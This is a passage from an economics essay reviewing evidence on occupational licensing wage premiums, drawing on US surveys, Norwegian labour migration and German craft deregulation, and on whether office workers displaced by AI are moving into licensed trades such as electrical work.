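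Licensing can also change the pay of the unlicensed workers in the comparison. Suppose electricians and warehouse workers both earn $28 an hour, and a new licence raises electricians' pay to $29. If the people it shuts out crowd into warehouses and push pay there down to $27, a survey will show a gap of $2, twice what the electricians gained. Dodini (2024) found evidence that employers can also pay unlicensed staff less because they worry less about losing them to a licensed job such as barbering.

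### Surveys of individual workers

The simplest way to estimate how much licences raise pay is to ask people what they earn and whether they hold a licence. Kleiner and Krueger (2008) did this in *The Prevalence and Effects of Occupational Licensing* and estimated a premium of about 15 per cent, roughly the same as for union membership. Using the Westat interviews of 2008, they estimated a premium of about 14 per cent in the 2009 version of their paper and about 18 per cent in the version published in 2013.

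*Analyzing the Labor Market Outcomes of Occupational Licensing* (Gittleman, Klee and Kleiner, 2018) used a much larger government survey from 2012, in which 28 per cent of 25,704 workers reported a licence or certification. These workers earned 23.6 per cent more than workers without one. The gap fell to 8.0 per cent once the researchers allowed for characteristics such as age, education and union membership, and to 6.5 per cent when they also compared people within the same detailed occupation. In that last comparison, union members earned 18.2 per cent more than non-members.

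A government-issued licence added about 7.5 per cent to pay if the holder's current job required it and nothing if it didn't. This makes it less likely that the premium merely reflects the kind of person who collects qualifications. But it could still reflect skill, because a licence that the job requires is better proof of relevant skill than one left over from an earlier career.

The results for certification are harder to explain by entry control. In occupations that not every state licenses, workers with a private certification earned 7.5 per cent more than workers with no credential, although a certification doesn't stop anyone else from doing the job. Workers with a government licence earned only 4.8 per cent more, though the difference may be due to chance. Gittleman and colleagues suggested that a credential might raise pay more by showing employers that its holder is competent than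 by keeping other people out. They were cautious because the survey didn't reliably separate licences from certifications. If they are right, an office worker who qualified as an electrician would have the same proof of competence as existing electricians, so their licences would give them little protection from her.

People's answers about licensing were also unreliable. All 138 physicians and surgeons in the survey should have had a licence, but only 107 reported a licence or certification. Such mistakes put licensed people in the unlicensed group, so the true premium may be larger than the estimate.

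The survey also asked what people had to do for their credentials. Pay was 5.3 per cent higher where the credential required courses or training, and 6.5 per cent higher where it required continuing education or periodic tests. Having to pass an initial exam or demonstrate skills made no detectable difference. That fits Friedman's view that an exam at the end of training is a weak barrier, but about 92 per cent of credential holders had faced this requirement, so its effect is hard to detect.

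Estimates from other countries cover a similar range. *Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations* (Hartley and Kleiner, 2026) used surveys from 44 countries and found that licensed workers earned 6 to 19 per cent more than comparable unlicensed ones.

### Redbird's finding of no premium

American states license different occupations and began doing so at different times, so researchers can compare electricians in a state that licenses them with electricians in a state that doesn't. This removes differences between jobs, but the states may still differ in other ways that affect pay. Strong unions, for example, may raise electricians' pay in a state that also licenses them. Comparing pay in one state before and after a new licensing law avoids this problem, but it requires more than one survey and works only if nothing else that affects pay, such as a building boom, changed at the same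 time. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) used differences between states and found that licensing raised wages and reduced employment.

Redbird (2017), in *Occupational licensing has no effect on wages*, used both kinds of comparison and came to the opposite conclusion. She searched the statutes and administrative codes of all 50 states for licensing laws, and combined them with survey data on more than 4.5 million workers in 500 occupations over 30 years. She compared the pay of licensed workers, such as hairdressers, with that of unlicensed workers in the same occupation and year in other states, and then followed pay in the years after each law.

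Redbird estimated that licensing lowered typical weekly pay by 0.19 to 1.23 per cent, and regarded this as no effect for most people. Pay fluctuated after a licensing law passed, but there was no lasting change even 20 years later. The number of workers in the occupation rose by more than 7 per cent on average. The proportion of women rose by about 2 per cent and the proportion of black workers by more than 3 per cent.

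Redbird's explanation is that unlicensed occupations have informal barriers of their own. An employer with no standard way of judging beginners may choose them through personal contacts or by personal taste. A licensing law replaces this with a published list of steps. Vocational schools then open to prepare people for the licence, and those who pass can show employers that the state considers them competent. If this explanation is right, a licence might help a former payroll clerk who knows nobody in the building trades.

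Deyo, Kleiner and Timmons (2018), in *A Response to "New Closed Shop"*, a paper for the free-market Mercatus Center, disputed Redbird's theory, data and method. One of their complaints was that she measured coverage rather than attainment, although many people in licensed occupations, such as most engineers, can work without a licence. Measuring coverage would make any premium look smaller. If a licence adds 7.5 per cent to its holder's pay and 41 per cent of electricians hold one, the average electrician gains only about 3 per cent. But it wouldn't make a gain look like a loss, or explain why the number of workers rose.

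Deyo and colleagues also calculated that the sample contained fewer than ten people for each occupation in each state and year. That is far too few to measure the effect on, say, dentists in Wyoming, but it matters less for an average across millions of people. The average is a bigger problem because it combines dentists, who train for years, with manicurists, who need little training. An average effect close to zero could hide a real premium in trades with long apprenticeships. The pay data also left out the self-employed, who make up about 14 per cent of licensed workers by Deyo and colleagues' estimate and include many contractors in the trades.

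Deyo and colleagues objected that Redbird had no true control group for the 7 per cent rise in employment, because she used only occupations that became at least partly licensed after 1970. States that had not yet licensed those occupations still provide a comparison, though perhaps an imperfect one. A more important problem may be that growing occupations have more members to campaign for a licence, in which case some of the growth would have happened anyway. Deyo and colleagues also said that Redbird's theory could not explain why professional associations lobby so hard for licences, and that she had not released her data by October 2018.

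Most of the evidence supports a modest premium, but the studies are not fully independent, because Kleiner co-wrote many of them as well as this reply. Redbird's employment result still gives reason to doubt that a licence always reduces the number of people who enter an occupation.

### Counting restrictive words

In the working paper *How State Occupational Licenses Affect Jobs and Salaries*, Makridis and McLaughlin (2024) measured how many rules an occupation faces, rather than whether it needs a licence. They trained software to find licensing rules in state regulations and assign them to broad groups of occupations, then counted words such as "shall", "must" and "required". An Idaho rule for plumbing apprentices contains six such words. It requires apprentices to register, pay a fee and work 8,000 hours under supervision, but one of the six words comes from a statement that no examination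 is required. Makridis and McLaughlin expected such errors to cancel out.

The study appeared in a journal in 2025. *Occupational licensing stifles economic growth and labor market equity*, the researchers' article in the San Diego Tribune, gives the main result, which is that a 10 per cent rise in restrictions increased hourly wages by 2 per cent and reduced employment by 4 per cent. The working paper had put the wage increase at 3.3 per cent and the fall in employment at 4.4 per cent. The wage effect shrank by more than a third, which suggests that it is sensitive to the choice of data or method.

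If restrictions affect pay only by reducing the number of workers, the published figures imply an elasticity of labour demand of about −2. At that elasticity, a licence that kept 200 newcomers out of the region with 1,000 electricians would prevent a pay cut for incumbents about half as large as the one it would prevent at −1.

These figures warrant caution. According to the working paper, restrictions nearly tripled after 2019. If the published effects held for such a large change, wages would have risen by about a quarter and employment would have fallen by more than a third. Nothing close to that happened in the American economy by 2022. The number of restrictive words is probably only a loose measure of how hard an occupation is to enter. The software put all construction and extraction jobs in one group, so the results can't separate electricians from carpenters.

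### Electricians and other building trades

The Bureau's 2014 article, based on state licensing laws from 1992 to 2007, estimates that licensing requirements such as a minimum age, a level of education or an examination raised electricians' wages by about 6 to 8 per cent. This is close to the 7.5 per cent that Gittleman and colleagues found for required licences in general.

Local licences had a larger effect. Electricians in places with their own licensing earned about 12 per cent more than state rules alone would explain. Local requirements can be stricter than the state's, as in Cook County, which includes Chicago, and an occupation may find it easier to control entry in a smaller area. But electricians in these places may also earn more for other reasons. *Analyzing the Influence of Occupational Licensing Duration on Labor Market Outcomes*, by Han and Kleiner, reports that Kleiner and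 Krueger found no premium for local licences on their own and the largest premiums for people licensed at more than one level of government.

Electricians in places with strict local licensing therefore probably earn a larger premium than average, while those who face only state requirements seem to earn about the average. The article reports no systematic effect of licensing on electricians' injuries or deaths, so the higher pay did not come with measurably safer work.

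There is less research on how licences affect pay in plumbing and other licensed building trades. The survey that Gittleman and colleagues used gives a rough idea. In occupations where workers averaged between 12.7 and 13.7 years of education, people with government licences earned 5.8 per cent more than those without. In occupations where workers averaged less education, there was no detectable premium. Most building trades probably belong to one of these two groups.

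### Why the premium takes years to appear

When a state introduces a licence, it usually exempts people who already do the work, a practice known as grandfathering. The workforce therefore shrinks only as these workers leave and fewer people replace them. Brookings (2018) points out that the effects of licensing can grow over time as a result. If 25 of a trade's 1,000 workers retire each year, at most about 250 replacements will have had to meet the new standard after a decade.

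Han and Kleiner studied 11 occupations that every state had licensed by 2013, using census data going back to 1950. They concluded that licensing takes at least ten years to have its full effect on wages, though this figure is approximate because it comes from a simple comparison of pay under older and newer laws. They also found that the longer a law had been in force, the more workers in the occupation earned, the more hours they worked, and the fewer of them there were. Earlier studies had found that barbers and massage therapists earned more under older laws, but found little sign of this among nurses.

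A licensed occupation can also tighten its requirements later, again for newcomers only. American accountants, for example, raised the education needed for a full licence from four years of university to five in the 1990s, and physical therapists raised theirs from a bachelor's degree to a doctorate by 2016.

Bae and colleagues found that the licensing premium rose slightly between 1983 and 2019, but the increase came from high-paying occupations, not middle- or low-paying ones. They also found that the premium fell, relative to that of graduates, for workers without a college education, a group that includes most tradespeople.

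Even if a new licence takes ten years to raise pay, it could protect incumbents from an influx much sooner. In normal times, a licence makes workers scarce only gradually, as incumbents retire. But if large numbers of office workers were trying to enter the trade, the licence would obstruct them from the day it took effect, while incumbents kept working under their exemption.

### The premium before and after an influx

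*Occupational Licensing and Labor Market Fluidity* (2025) provides more direct evidence that licences obstruct entry. It reports that they deter people with and without jobs, but have a smaller effect on those without. Office workers who have lost their jobs might therefore be harder to keep out than employed people considering a career change.

According to the Bureau's article, the economist Jeffrey Perloff found in a study of construction wages that state regulation made the supply of electricians highly inelastic, more so than the supply of plumbers or labourers. When demand rose, the number of electricians changed little, so their pay rose instead. That suggests licensing can hold back entry during a building boom, but not necessarily through years of weak demand for office workers.

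At an outside wage of $28 an hour, a premium of 7.5 per cent is worth $2.10 an hour, almost the same as the $2.13 that would repay the assumed cost of training. A premium of this size can therefore exist without any limit on the number of workers, so it isn't enough to show that licensing imposes one.

In two hypothetical regions, electricians earn $30.13 an hour and similar workers without a licence earn $28. One region licenses anyone who completes the training, and the other fixes the number of electricians. A survey would find a premium of 7.6 per cent in both. If AI then reduces the unlicensed wage to $20 and demand for electrical work doesn't change, electricians in the region with a fixed number still earn $30.13, and their premium rises to 51 per cent. In the open region, people keep entering the trade until electricians earn $22.13. Their premium also rises, to 10.7 per cent, even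 though they have lost $8 an hour.

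## What happened when competition reached protected trades

An influx of workers can show whether a trade limits its numbers or is open to anybody who trains for it, which a survey of pay can't. Norway had such an influx after 2004, when ten countries, most of them in central and eastern Europe, joined the European Union. Norway isn't in the EU, but it belongs to the European Economic Area, whose citizens may work in any member country. Røed, Schøne and Strøm report in *Train or Hire?* that the number of people moving to Norway for work rose from a couple of thousand in 2004 to about 25,000 in 2012. About a third of those who came after 2003 went into construction.

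Most of the foreign workers entered trades such as painting and joinery, where an employer could hire a carpenter from Poland straight away. Electricians needed a certificate from a government directorate, and those who had trained abroad had to pass tests to get it unless they came from a neighbouring Nordic country. Insurers and building inspectors also wanted qualified people to do plumbing and electrical work, and rarely accepted foreign qualifications.

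Licensing greatly slowed the entry of immigrants but didn't stop it. *Labour Immigration and Union Strength* (Finseraas, Røed and Schøne, 2018) reports that by 2013 immigrants made up close to half the workforce in several unlicensed trades. Røed and colleagues compared occupations rather than whole trades, and found that the immigrant share rose to about 9 per cent in licensed occupations and more than 20 per cent in unlicensed ones.

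Economists treat this as a natural experiment, a real event that changes conditions for one group but not a similar one, letting them compare the two. Electricians and carpenters worked on the same buildings and went through the same booms, but only the carpenters faced large numbers of new competitors.

### Pay in the trades that migrants entered

*Immigration and Wages* (Bratsberg and Raaum, 2012) uses payroll records for 1998 to 2005, so it covers only the start of the inflow from eastern Europe. It divides construction firms into 16 trades. Over the eight years, the immigrant share doubled in carpentry and rose by half in painting but hardly changed in electrical work or plumbing. The pay of electricians and plumbers therefore gives some idea of what carpenters and painters would have earned without the newcomers.

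Their main equation, slightly simplified, is:

log of wage = θ × log(1 + M/N) + effects of the trade, the year and the individual worker

Bratsberg and Raaum estimated that a 10 per cent rise in the number of immigrants in a trade cuts natives' pay by about 0.6 per cent when immigrants are 8.5 per cent of the workforce, the average in the data.

The effect sounds tiny because, at that share, 10 per cent more immigrants adds less than 1 per cent to the workforce. In the region with 1,000 electricians on $30 an hour, 200 fully trained newcomers would make M/N 0.2, and the wage would fall to about $26.29. The earlier calculation gave $25 because it assumed an elasticity of labour demand of −1, while the Norwegian estimate corresponds to about −1.4.

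The true effect per newcomer may be smaller than estimated, because payroll records miss people who work for cash, people whom foreign contractors send to Norway, and builders employed by temporary agencies. If there were 50 per cent more immigrants than the records show, the estimated effect (θ) would be about 30 per cent closer to zero.

Bratsberg and Raaum checked whether electricians and plumbers were doing well for some other reason, such as new technology. They looked at people who had the same four diplomas, in carpentry, painting, plumbing and electrical work, but worked outside construction, for example in factories or public utilities. If technology had favoured electricians, their pay should have pulled ahead there too. It didn't, which makes competition from immigrants the more convincing explanation.

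*The Effect of Labor Migration on Native Wages* (Kazaz 2013), a master's thesis at the University of Oslo, extended the analysis to 2011 and again found that natives' pay grew more slowly where the immigrant share rose. Citizens of the new EU countries accounted for most of the downward pressure.

### Why average pay hid the loss

Bratsberg and Raaum found that immigration had almost no effect on pay when they compared pay without following individual workers. This was because low-paid natives were leaving the trades that immigrants entered, which raised the average pay of those who remained.

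A trade's average pay can rise even when everyone who stays takes a cut, if enough low-paid workers leave. Suppose five painters earn $20 an hour and five earn $30, for an average of $25. If everyone's pay falls by 4 per cent and three of the low-paid painters leave, the remaining seven earn an average of $26.06. Departures also inflated pay growth in Norway. The average pay of native painters rose by 3.7 per cent a year, but by only 2.7 per cent once Bratsberg and Raaum left out people who had quit construction early in the period.

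Of the natives who had worked in construction before 2001, 27 per cent had left by 2005. Half of those who left had a job elsewhere, about 36 per cent were receiving a welfare benefit such as a disability pension, and the rest had neither. Where the immigrant share was one percentage point higher, natives were 0.2 percentage points more likely to have moved onto benefits, but no more likely to have moved to another job. Bratsberg and Raaum don't claim to have shown that immigration caused these exits. If it did, a study that covers only the pay of people still working in a trade will understate the total loss to those who stayed and those who left.

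Customers gained from the competition. Bratsberg and Raaum estimated that 10 per cent more immigrants in a trade cut its prices by 1.1 per cent, a larger fall than in natives' wages, probably because the newcomers were cheaper to employ. This estimate is less secure than the one for wages, because Norway's official price indices for building work rest largely on firms' costs and because the result depends heavily on electrical work and plumbing, where prices rose fastest. Without those two trades, the estimated fall in prices shrinks by two-thirds, to about 0.4 per cent.

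### Ten years after the border opened

Finseraas and colleagues studied the much larger inflow that followed. Using a database of Norwegian licensing rules, they counted a native tradesman as protected if a large share of people with his vocational training worked in licensed occupations. The share was 75 per cent for people trained as plumbers and 58.5 per cent for electricians, but only 2 per cent for a group that included carpenters and painters. The licensing requirements for these kinds of training did not change after 2003, so the protected trades hadn't obtained their licences in response to the newcomers.

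They first compared men who stayed in the same job before and after 2004. Competition lowered exposed men's hourly pay by about 2 per cent relative to protected men's. The reduction was 0.9 per cent from 2004 to 2008, small enough to be due to chance, but 4.6 per cent from 2009 to 2013.

For an electrician earning $30 an hour, 0.9 per cent is 27 cents an hour and 4.6 per cent is $1.38. If he worked 2,000 hours a year, avoiding losses of this size would have saved him about $16,500 over the ten years, five-sixths of it in the second half.

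Finseraas and colleagues then followed about 43,000 men who had worked in construction in 2003, whether or not they kept their jobs. They weighted the protected men to match the exposed men on earlier pay, age, union membership and other characteristics. From 2003 to 2013, the exposed men spent about a third of a year less in employment than the protected men. By 2013 their hourly pay was lower by 19 per cent of a standard deviation, or roughly 9 per cent. That is about twice the gap among men who stayed in the same job, so those who had to change jobs probably lost the most.

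These later results are harder to attribute to immigration alone. The period from 2009 to 2013 began with a worldwide recession, which may have hurt carpenters more than electricians because carpenters depend on new building, while electricians also do maintenance. Finseraas and colleagues attribute the widening gap to continued immigration, which is plausible because pay in the two groups had moved together before 2004. But they didn't repeat the comparison with tradesmen outside construction.

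Norway also limited how far pay could fall. From 2005 it extended collectively agreed minimum terms to all construction workers in the Oslo area, and by 2007 the rule covered the whole country. Without that rule, newcomers could have undercut carpenters and painters further, and a licence would probably have been worth more to those who had one.

All these figures measure the pay of exposed workers relative to protected ones, so they don't show how much a licence kept electricians' pay from falling. Part of the gap could come from a rise in electricians' pay, because cheaper carpentry may have led people to build more houses, which need wiring. Electricians would have gained because the competition was in other trades, and they wouldn't gain in the same way if office workers were trying to become electricians as well.

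The same pattern appears outside construction, where licences played little part. *Opening the Floodgates* (Bratsberg, Moxnes and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 3,000 Norwegian occupations and found that between 2005 and 2014 wages grew about 3 per cent less in those most exposed to immigration than in those least exposed. The average effect on natives' real income was close to zero, because immigrants also bought goods and services, which raised demand for other people's work.

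### What the Norwegian licence kept out

Norway's rules made it harder for people with foreign training to work as electricians, but they didn't cap the number of electricians, and Norwegians who already held a certificate could still enter and leave the trade. Bratsberg and Raaum found that in a typical year, as many certified native electricians worked outside construction as inside it. In 2005, after a building boom, 23 per cent of the qualified native electricians in the trade had recently worked outside construction, compared with 16 per cent of carpenters. Bratsberg and Raaum concluded that in the short run the requirements held back immigrants more than natives.

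A Norwegian bank clerk could also have become an electrician by the usual route, two years at a vocational school followed by two as an apprentice. Few people seem to have had reason to do so, because unemployment in Norway was among the lowest in Europe. The Norwegian experience therefore shows that a licence can hold off trained foreigners for a decade, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a licence would hold off natives who had lost their jobs and were willing to retrain.

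### Fewer apprentices in the open trades

Competition from trained workers also reduced the number of apprentices. Training an apprentice costs a firm money at first, so a firm has less reason to do it when it can easily hire someone who already knows the work. Røed and colleagues tested this with records of Norwegian construction firms that had at least five employees. Before 2004, apprentice numbers followed similar trends in exposed firms, such as painters, and sheltered ones, such as electrical contractors. Afterwards, apprentice numbers in exposed firms fell by about 25 per cent relative to those in sheltered firms.

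The decline started slowly, perhaps because firms let existing apprentices finish, and continued for years. Røed and colleagues found almost the same result after allowing for the number of local students on building courses, so a lack of interest among young people doesn't seem to explain it. Norway pays firms a grant for each apprentice, worth about €14,000 in 2016, but this didn't prevent the decline.

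*Labor Migration as a Source of Institutional Change* (2023) draws on 73 interviews with people in the Danish and Australian construction industries, and similarly concludes that labour migration weakened the incentive to take part in coordinated training.

In the licensed electrical trade, firms kept taking on apprentices because they couldn't easily hire foreign electricians instead. This protected existing electricians from foreign competition and let other natives keep entering the trade through apprenticeships. Carpenters, by contrast, faced more trained competitors, and local beginners had fewer openings.

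These results would not carry over directly to displaced office workers, who would arrive untrained. A painting firm can't replace its apprentices with former accountants who have never painted a house. But it could take on the accountants as apprentices, which would increase competition for training places and probably leave fewer for school-leavers.

### Immigrants who obtained a Danish licence

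The immigrants who got into protected trades seem to have fared relatively well. *Reducing the Immigrant Wage Gap Through Skill Regulation* (2026) compared the pay of everyone aged 35 to 45 in Denmark's four largest construction trades between 2010 and 2019. Danish law requires plumbers and electricians, but not carpenters and bricklayers, to hold a certificate, which amounts to a licence.

The pay gap between immigrants and natives was much wider in the unprotected trades, even for immigrants with a certificate. Certification also raised immigrants' pay more than twice as much in the protected trades as in the unprotected ones. The study suggests that regulation leaves employers less opportunity to discriminate. Another possibility is that only particularly able or persistent immigrants become plumbers and electricians in Denmark. The study covered fewer than 3,000 immigrants, and it compared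 pay gaps rather than measuring what happened when more people arrived.

If employers pay licensed newcomers nearly as much as natives, the newcomers can't undercut natives by accepting low pay. But similar pay suggests that employers see them as about equally useful, which makes each newcomer a full competitor. The Danish result is therefore more encouraging for a former office worker who qualifies as an electrician than for existing electricians.

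### Germany opened the right to run a firm

Until 2004, Germany required a master craftsman's certificate to open a business in most crafts. Earning one took about two years of courses after an apprenticeship and usually some years of work. The examination alone cost between €2,000 and €10,000. In January 2004 Germany dropped this requirement for 53 crafts, including tile laying and costume tailoring. The count is 52 in *Entry Barriers and the Labor Market Outcomes of Incumbent Workers* (Lergetporer, Ruhose and Simon, 2018).

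The certificate was a contractor's licence, like North Carolina's. Employees could already lay tiles without one of their own, so the reform only made it easier to run a firm.

Germany kept the requirement for electricians, plumbers and most other large crafts, mainly for safety reasons. It loosened the rule somewhat for journeymen in 35 of the crafts that stayed regulated, letting them open a firm after six years in the trade, including four in a leading position. The number of firms in the regulated crafts still stayed almost constant, while the number in the deregulated crafts doubled by 2006 and more than tripled by 2014.

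Lergetporer and colleagues used social security records to follow employees who had worked in the same craft and firm for three years before the reform. They compared those in deregulated crafts with those in regulated crafts, and weighted the second group to resemble the first in earlier pay, age, education, industry and other characteristics. From 2004 to 2014, employees in the deregulated crafts earned on average 2.3 per cent less than they would have if their pay had kept up with the comparison group's. The loss grew to 4.3 per cent by 2014.

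Their risk of unemployment also rose by 0.7 percentage points, about a fifth of the overall rate among the workers studied, who had all held stable jobs before the reform. Both effects were about twice as large at firms with fewer than 20 employees, which were more likely to be craft businesses and so to face the new competition.

These losses are small for a market in which the number of firms tripled. Lergetporer and colleagues cite a reform in Mexico that increased the number of firms by only 5 per cent and reduced the income of existing businesses by 3 per cent. American truck and airline workers lost 10 to 15 per cent after deregulation.

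### Why tripling the firms did so little

Many of the new German firms were one-person businesses, whose share of firms in the deregulated crafts rose from 24 per cent in 1995 to 61 per cent in 2012. About half or more of the new firms closed within five years, compared with about 30 per cent before the reform. Lergetporer and colleagues also looked at employees who disappeared from the social security records, some of whom had probably gone into business for themselves. They had earned 11 per cent less than other workers in 2003, which suggests that the new owners were not the trade's strongest members.

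The reform turned the licence into a voluntary certification, so customers could still choose a firm with a master's certificate. Lergetporer and colleagues cite research by Fredriksen and others showing that customers continued to value the certificate. A tile layer without one could compete for the work, but sometimes at a disadvantage. But the number of people taking the master's examination in the deregulated crafts fell by 60 per cent, so many earlier candidates had apparently wanted the legal right more than the proof of skill.

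A more basic reason is that the reform brought in few additional workers. The number of employees in the deregulated crafts fell by about 8 per cent relative to the regulated ones. When a tile layer leaves his employer to start his own business, the number of tiling firms rises but the number of tile layers stays the same. He may charge less than his old employer, but he doesn't add to the labour supply as a former bank clerk who took up tiling would.

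The small effect in Germany is therefore weak evidence that an influx of office workers would lower pay only slightly. But it suggests that a contractor's licence protects employees much less than you would expect from the number of firms it keeps out.

### Why the German studies disagree

Even the modest losses are uncertain. Lergetporer and colleagues had records for thousands of workers, but the same changes in the trade affect all tile layers in Germany, so the reform provides only about as many independent comparisons as there are occupations. When they allowed for this, their estimates for pay and unemployment were no longer statistically different from zero.

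Damelang, Haupt and Abraham (2018), in *Economic consequences of occupational deregulation*, also used social security records, but followed a different group of employees and found a loss of only about 0.65 per cent. They stopped four years after the reform, when the losses in Lergetporer and colleagues' data were only beginning to show. New firms take time to win customers, and employers rarely cut wages in cash terms, so a shorter study would probably find a smaller loss.

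Studies based on the German microcensus, a large household survey, have found no clear effect. Sonntag and Lutter (2018) found no loss among employees or the self-employed in the data for 2002 to 2007. Lergetporer and colleagues also found none after allowing for age and education, and they cite similar work by Fredriksen. Unlike the social security records, the survey includes business owners, who had more to lose from the reform than their employees. But its respondents change over time, so it can't track individual owners. It also records net income in bands, which makes a loss of 2 per cent hard to detect.

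These results are compatible if long-serving employees lost a little and the average income in the trade hardly changed. The comparison groups may explain some of the remaining disagreement. About 77 per cent of workers in the deregulated crafts were in manufacturing, against 38 per cent in the regulated ones, and the recession of 2009 hit German manufacturers hard. Before Lergetporer and colleagues weighted the groups to allow for such differences, they estimated an average pay loss of 4 per cent, nearly twice the weighted figure.

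The surveys find no reliable sign that business owners suffered losses in crafts where the number of firms tripled. Either competition was already strong before 2004, or the new firms mostly took small jobs that established firms could do without. In both cases, the licence had been adding less to its holders' earnings than one would expect from the surge in new firms.

In February 2020 Germany restored the master's certificate requirement for 12 of the crafts it had deregulated in 2004, including tile laying and parquet laying. Firms that had opened without the certificate could keep trading, so the rule left existing competition in place and gave people who had entered since 2004 some protection from new entrants.

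### From migrants to displaced office workers

Norway's experience is the better guide to an AI-driven influx, because many additional workers wanted jobs there. Displaced office workers would differ from the migrants in several ways, some of which could make their effect on the trades larger and others smaller.

The most important difference is that displaced workers could meet the licensing requirements. A Polish electrician in Oslo had a foreign qualification, probably spoke little Norwegian and faced a lengthy process to get his training approved. A displaced clerk would have none of these problems, so once she had trained, licensing would protect existing electricians less against her than it did against him.

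A Polish electrician arriving in Norway could have wired a house on his first day, so the licence was what kept him out. But a clerk displaced by AI would be a beginner in any trade, so even unlicensed trades would have more time to adjust than Norwegian carpenters had. The gap between protected and unprotected trades should therefore be smaller at first than it was in Norway. The Norwegian gap grew for a decade as more migrants arrived, but an AI-driven gap could shrink as natives finished their training.

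Some displaced professionals would have savings or a partner's income to live on while they trained, which many migrants lacked, and this would make a licence easier to get. But migrants had reason to accept lower pay than Norwegians would, because wages at home were much lower. An office worker used to a higher salary might refuse an apprentice's wage until she gave up hope of finding anything better, which would reduce the competition in the meantime.

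Many displaced office workers would also be older than a typical apprentice. This favours existing tradespeople, because older people need a larger wage premium to make training worthwhile, and some couldn't do heavy work.

Displaced workers would hurt demand more than migrants did. An immigrant who settles in a country needs housing, which creates work for builders. Bratsberg, Moxnes and their co-authors found that this kind of extra spending offset much of the pressure on natives' incomes. Someone who loses an office job already has a home and is likely to put off replacing the bathroom, which would lower pay in both licensed and unlicensed trades. The difference from Norwegian construction may be smaller than it seems, because about half of the immigrants in the payroll data were not registered as residents and probably spent much of their pay in their home countries.

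Migrants can also leave when work becomes scarce. Swedish builders moved to Norway during a slump at home in the 1990s, and their numbers there fell once the Swedish industry recovered. A displaced native worker has no labour market in another country to return to, and she can't return to her old occupation if AI has taken it over, so the extra competition would probably last longer than competition from migrants.

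The number of displaced office workers who would enter the trades is uncertain. Norwegian construction absorbed about a third of the labour migrants who arrived after 2003, partly because many already had a building trade. Office workers would spread across more occupations, including care work, teaching and sales, and many would prefer almost any of these to working on a building site. A smaller share entering the trades would put less pressure on pay, but if AI displaced enough people, even a small share could exceed the number of training places.

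## Whether displaced office workers are reaching the trades

Nobody appears to have counted the people who have left or lost office work because of AI and then entered a trade. Yoder (2026), in *Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs*, reports that researchers have little information on how many workers or students are retraining because of AI. There are good figures on office jobs and some on apprentices, but hardly any on people moving from office jobs into apprenticeships. As of late 2026, the available figures suggest that young people are finding it harder to start an office career, but they don't show large numbers of office workers entering the trades.

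### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The most detailed figures come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford Digital Economy Lab study of ADP payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time American workers a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. The exposed jobs now had 89 young workers for every 110 they would have had if they had kept pace with the rest. That is a shortfall of 19 per cent, up from 15 per cent in July 2025.

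The 19 per cent gap opened mainly because firms hired fewer of these young people, not because more of them quit or lost their jobs. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed group still grew by about 4 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent across the whole sample.

The person most affected so far is therefore probably a 23-year-old graduate who can't find a first office job, rather than a 45-year-old payroll clerk who has lost her job. This shouldn't reassure existing electricians, because the graduate has longer to recover the cost of training. If she qualifies at 27 and works until 65, she needs a premium of $1.78 an hour to recover $60,000, compared with $2.13 for someone with 25 working years left.

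### Whether AI caused the gap

Critics objected as soon as the first version of the Stanford study appeared in August 2025, according to Fortune. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors say they are describing a pattern and haven't shown that AI caused it. Higher interest rates, for example, could have hurt technology firms just as AI tools were spreading. Yoder notes that some economists also suspect companies of blaming AI for layoffs that reverse over-hiring during the pandemic.

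These explanations don't account for the whole gap. It remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations, or adjust for interest rates and remote work. It also kept widening long after interest rates peaked. The declines occurred mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the work themselves. Federal administrative records show a similar pattern by age and industry.

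But the gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for the education each occupation requires. That could mean something other than AI has hurt graduates' jobs, or that AI is best at textbook knowledge, in which case accounting for education removes part of AI's real effect. Exposed and less exposed jobs had also begun to diverge before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic, although their relative position was roughly back to normal by its release in November 2022.

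The gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys, perhaps because the sample overrepresents exposed occupations and includes few firms with fewer than ten employees. In a summary of the update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, the researchers add that their estimates that account for changes in each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method.

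The comparison may also count some people twice. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, and five who would have answered customers' emails become maintenance workers instead. Exposed employment falls to 95 and other employment rises to 105, so the gap is 9.5 per cent, although only 5 per cent of the exposed group has moved. Such people could account for some of the 10 per cent growth in less exposed jobs, but the published totals don't show who moved where.

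A graduate who can't find office work may apply for an apprenticeship whether the cause is AI or high interest rates. For tradespeople, the cause matters mainly because it affects how long the added competition will last. If the cause is high interest rates, office hiring should eventually recover, and fewer graduates will apply.

### More young apprentices

The number of people aged 24 and under in registered American apprenticeships rose by 20 per cent from 2022 to 2024, according to federal data that Yoder cites. Registered apprenticeships also exist outside the building trades, so this isn't a count of new electricians and plumbers. The figure also doesn't separate school-leavers from graduates, and it ends in 2024, before most of the widening that the Stanford researchers have measured since July 2025.

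The rise may also be partly a recovery from an earlier fall. NPR's *America needs carpenters and plumbers. Try telling that to Gen Z* (2023) reports that on Handshake, a recruitment site, the rate at which young people applied for technical jobs such as plumbing and electrical work fell by 49 per cent between 2020 and 2022. Applications on one site don't measure apprentice enrolment, but if interest in the trades as a whole had halved, a 20 per cent rise would have restored only about a fifth of the loss.

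The evidence that graduates are entering apprenticeships is anecdotal. Hsu (2026), in *She went to college to become a social worker*, reports that apprenticeships are attracting people of all backgrounds, including graduates, and features an electrical training centre in Columbus, Ohio. AFP's *'Job forever'* (2026) describes trade schools as newly fashionable. Entrepreneur's *Blue-Collar Careers Were Supposed to Be AI-Proof* states that white-collar workers are "fleeing to the trades", but gives no number. These reports show that some people are making the move, or at least considering it, but not even roughly how many. No published count of trade-school enrolment seems to separate former office workers from other students.

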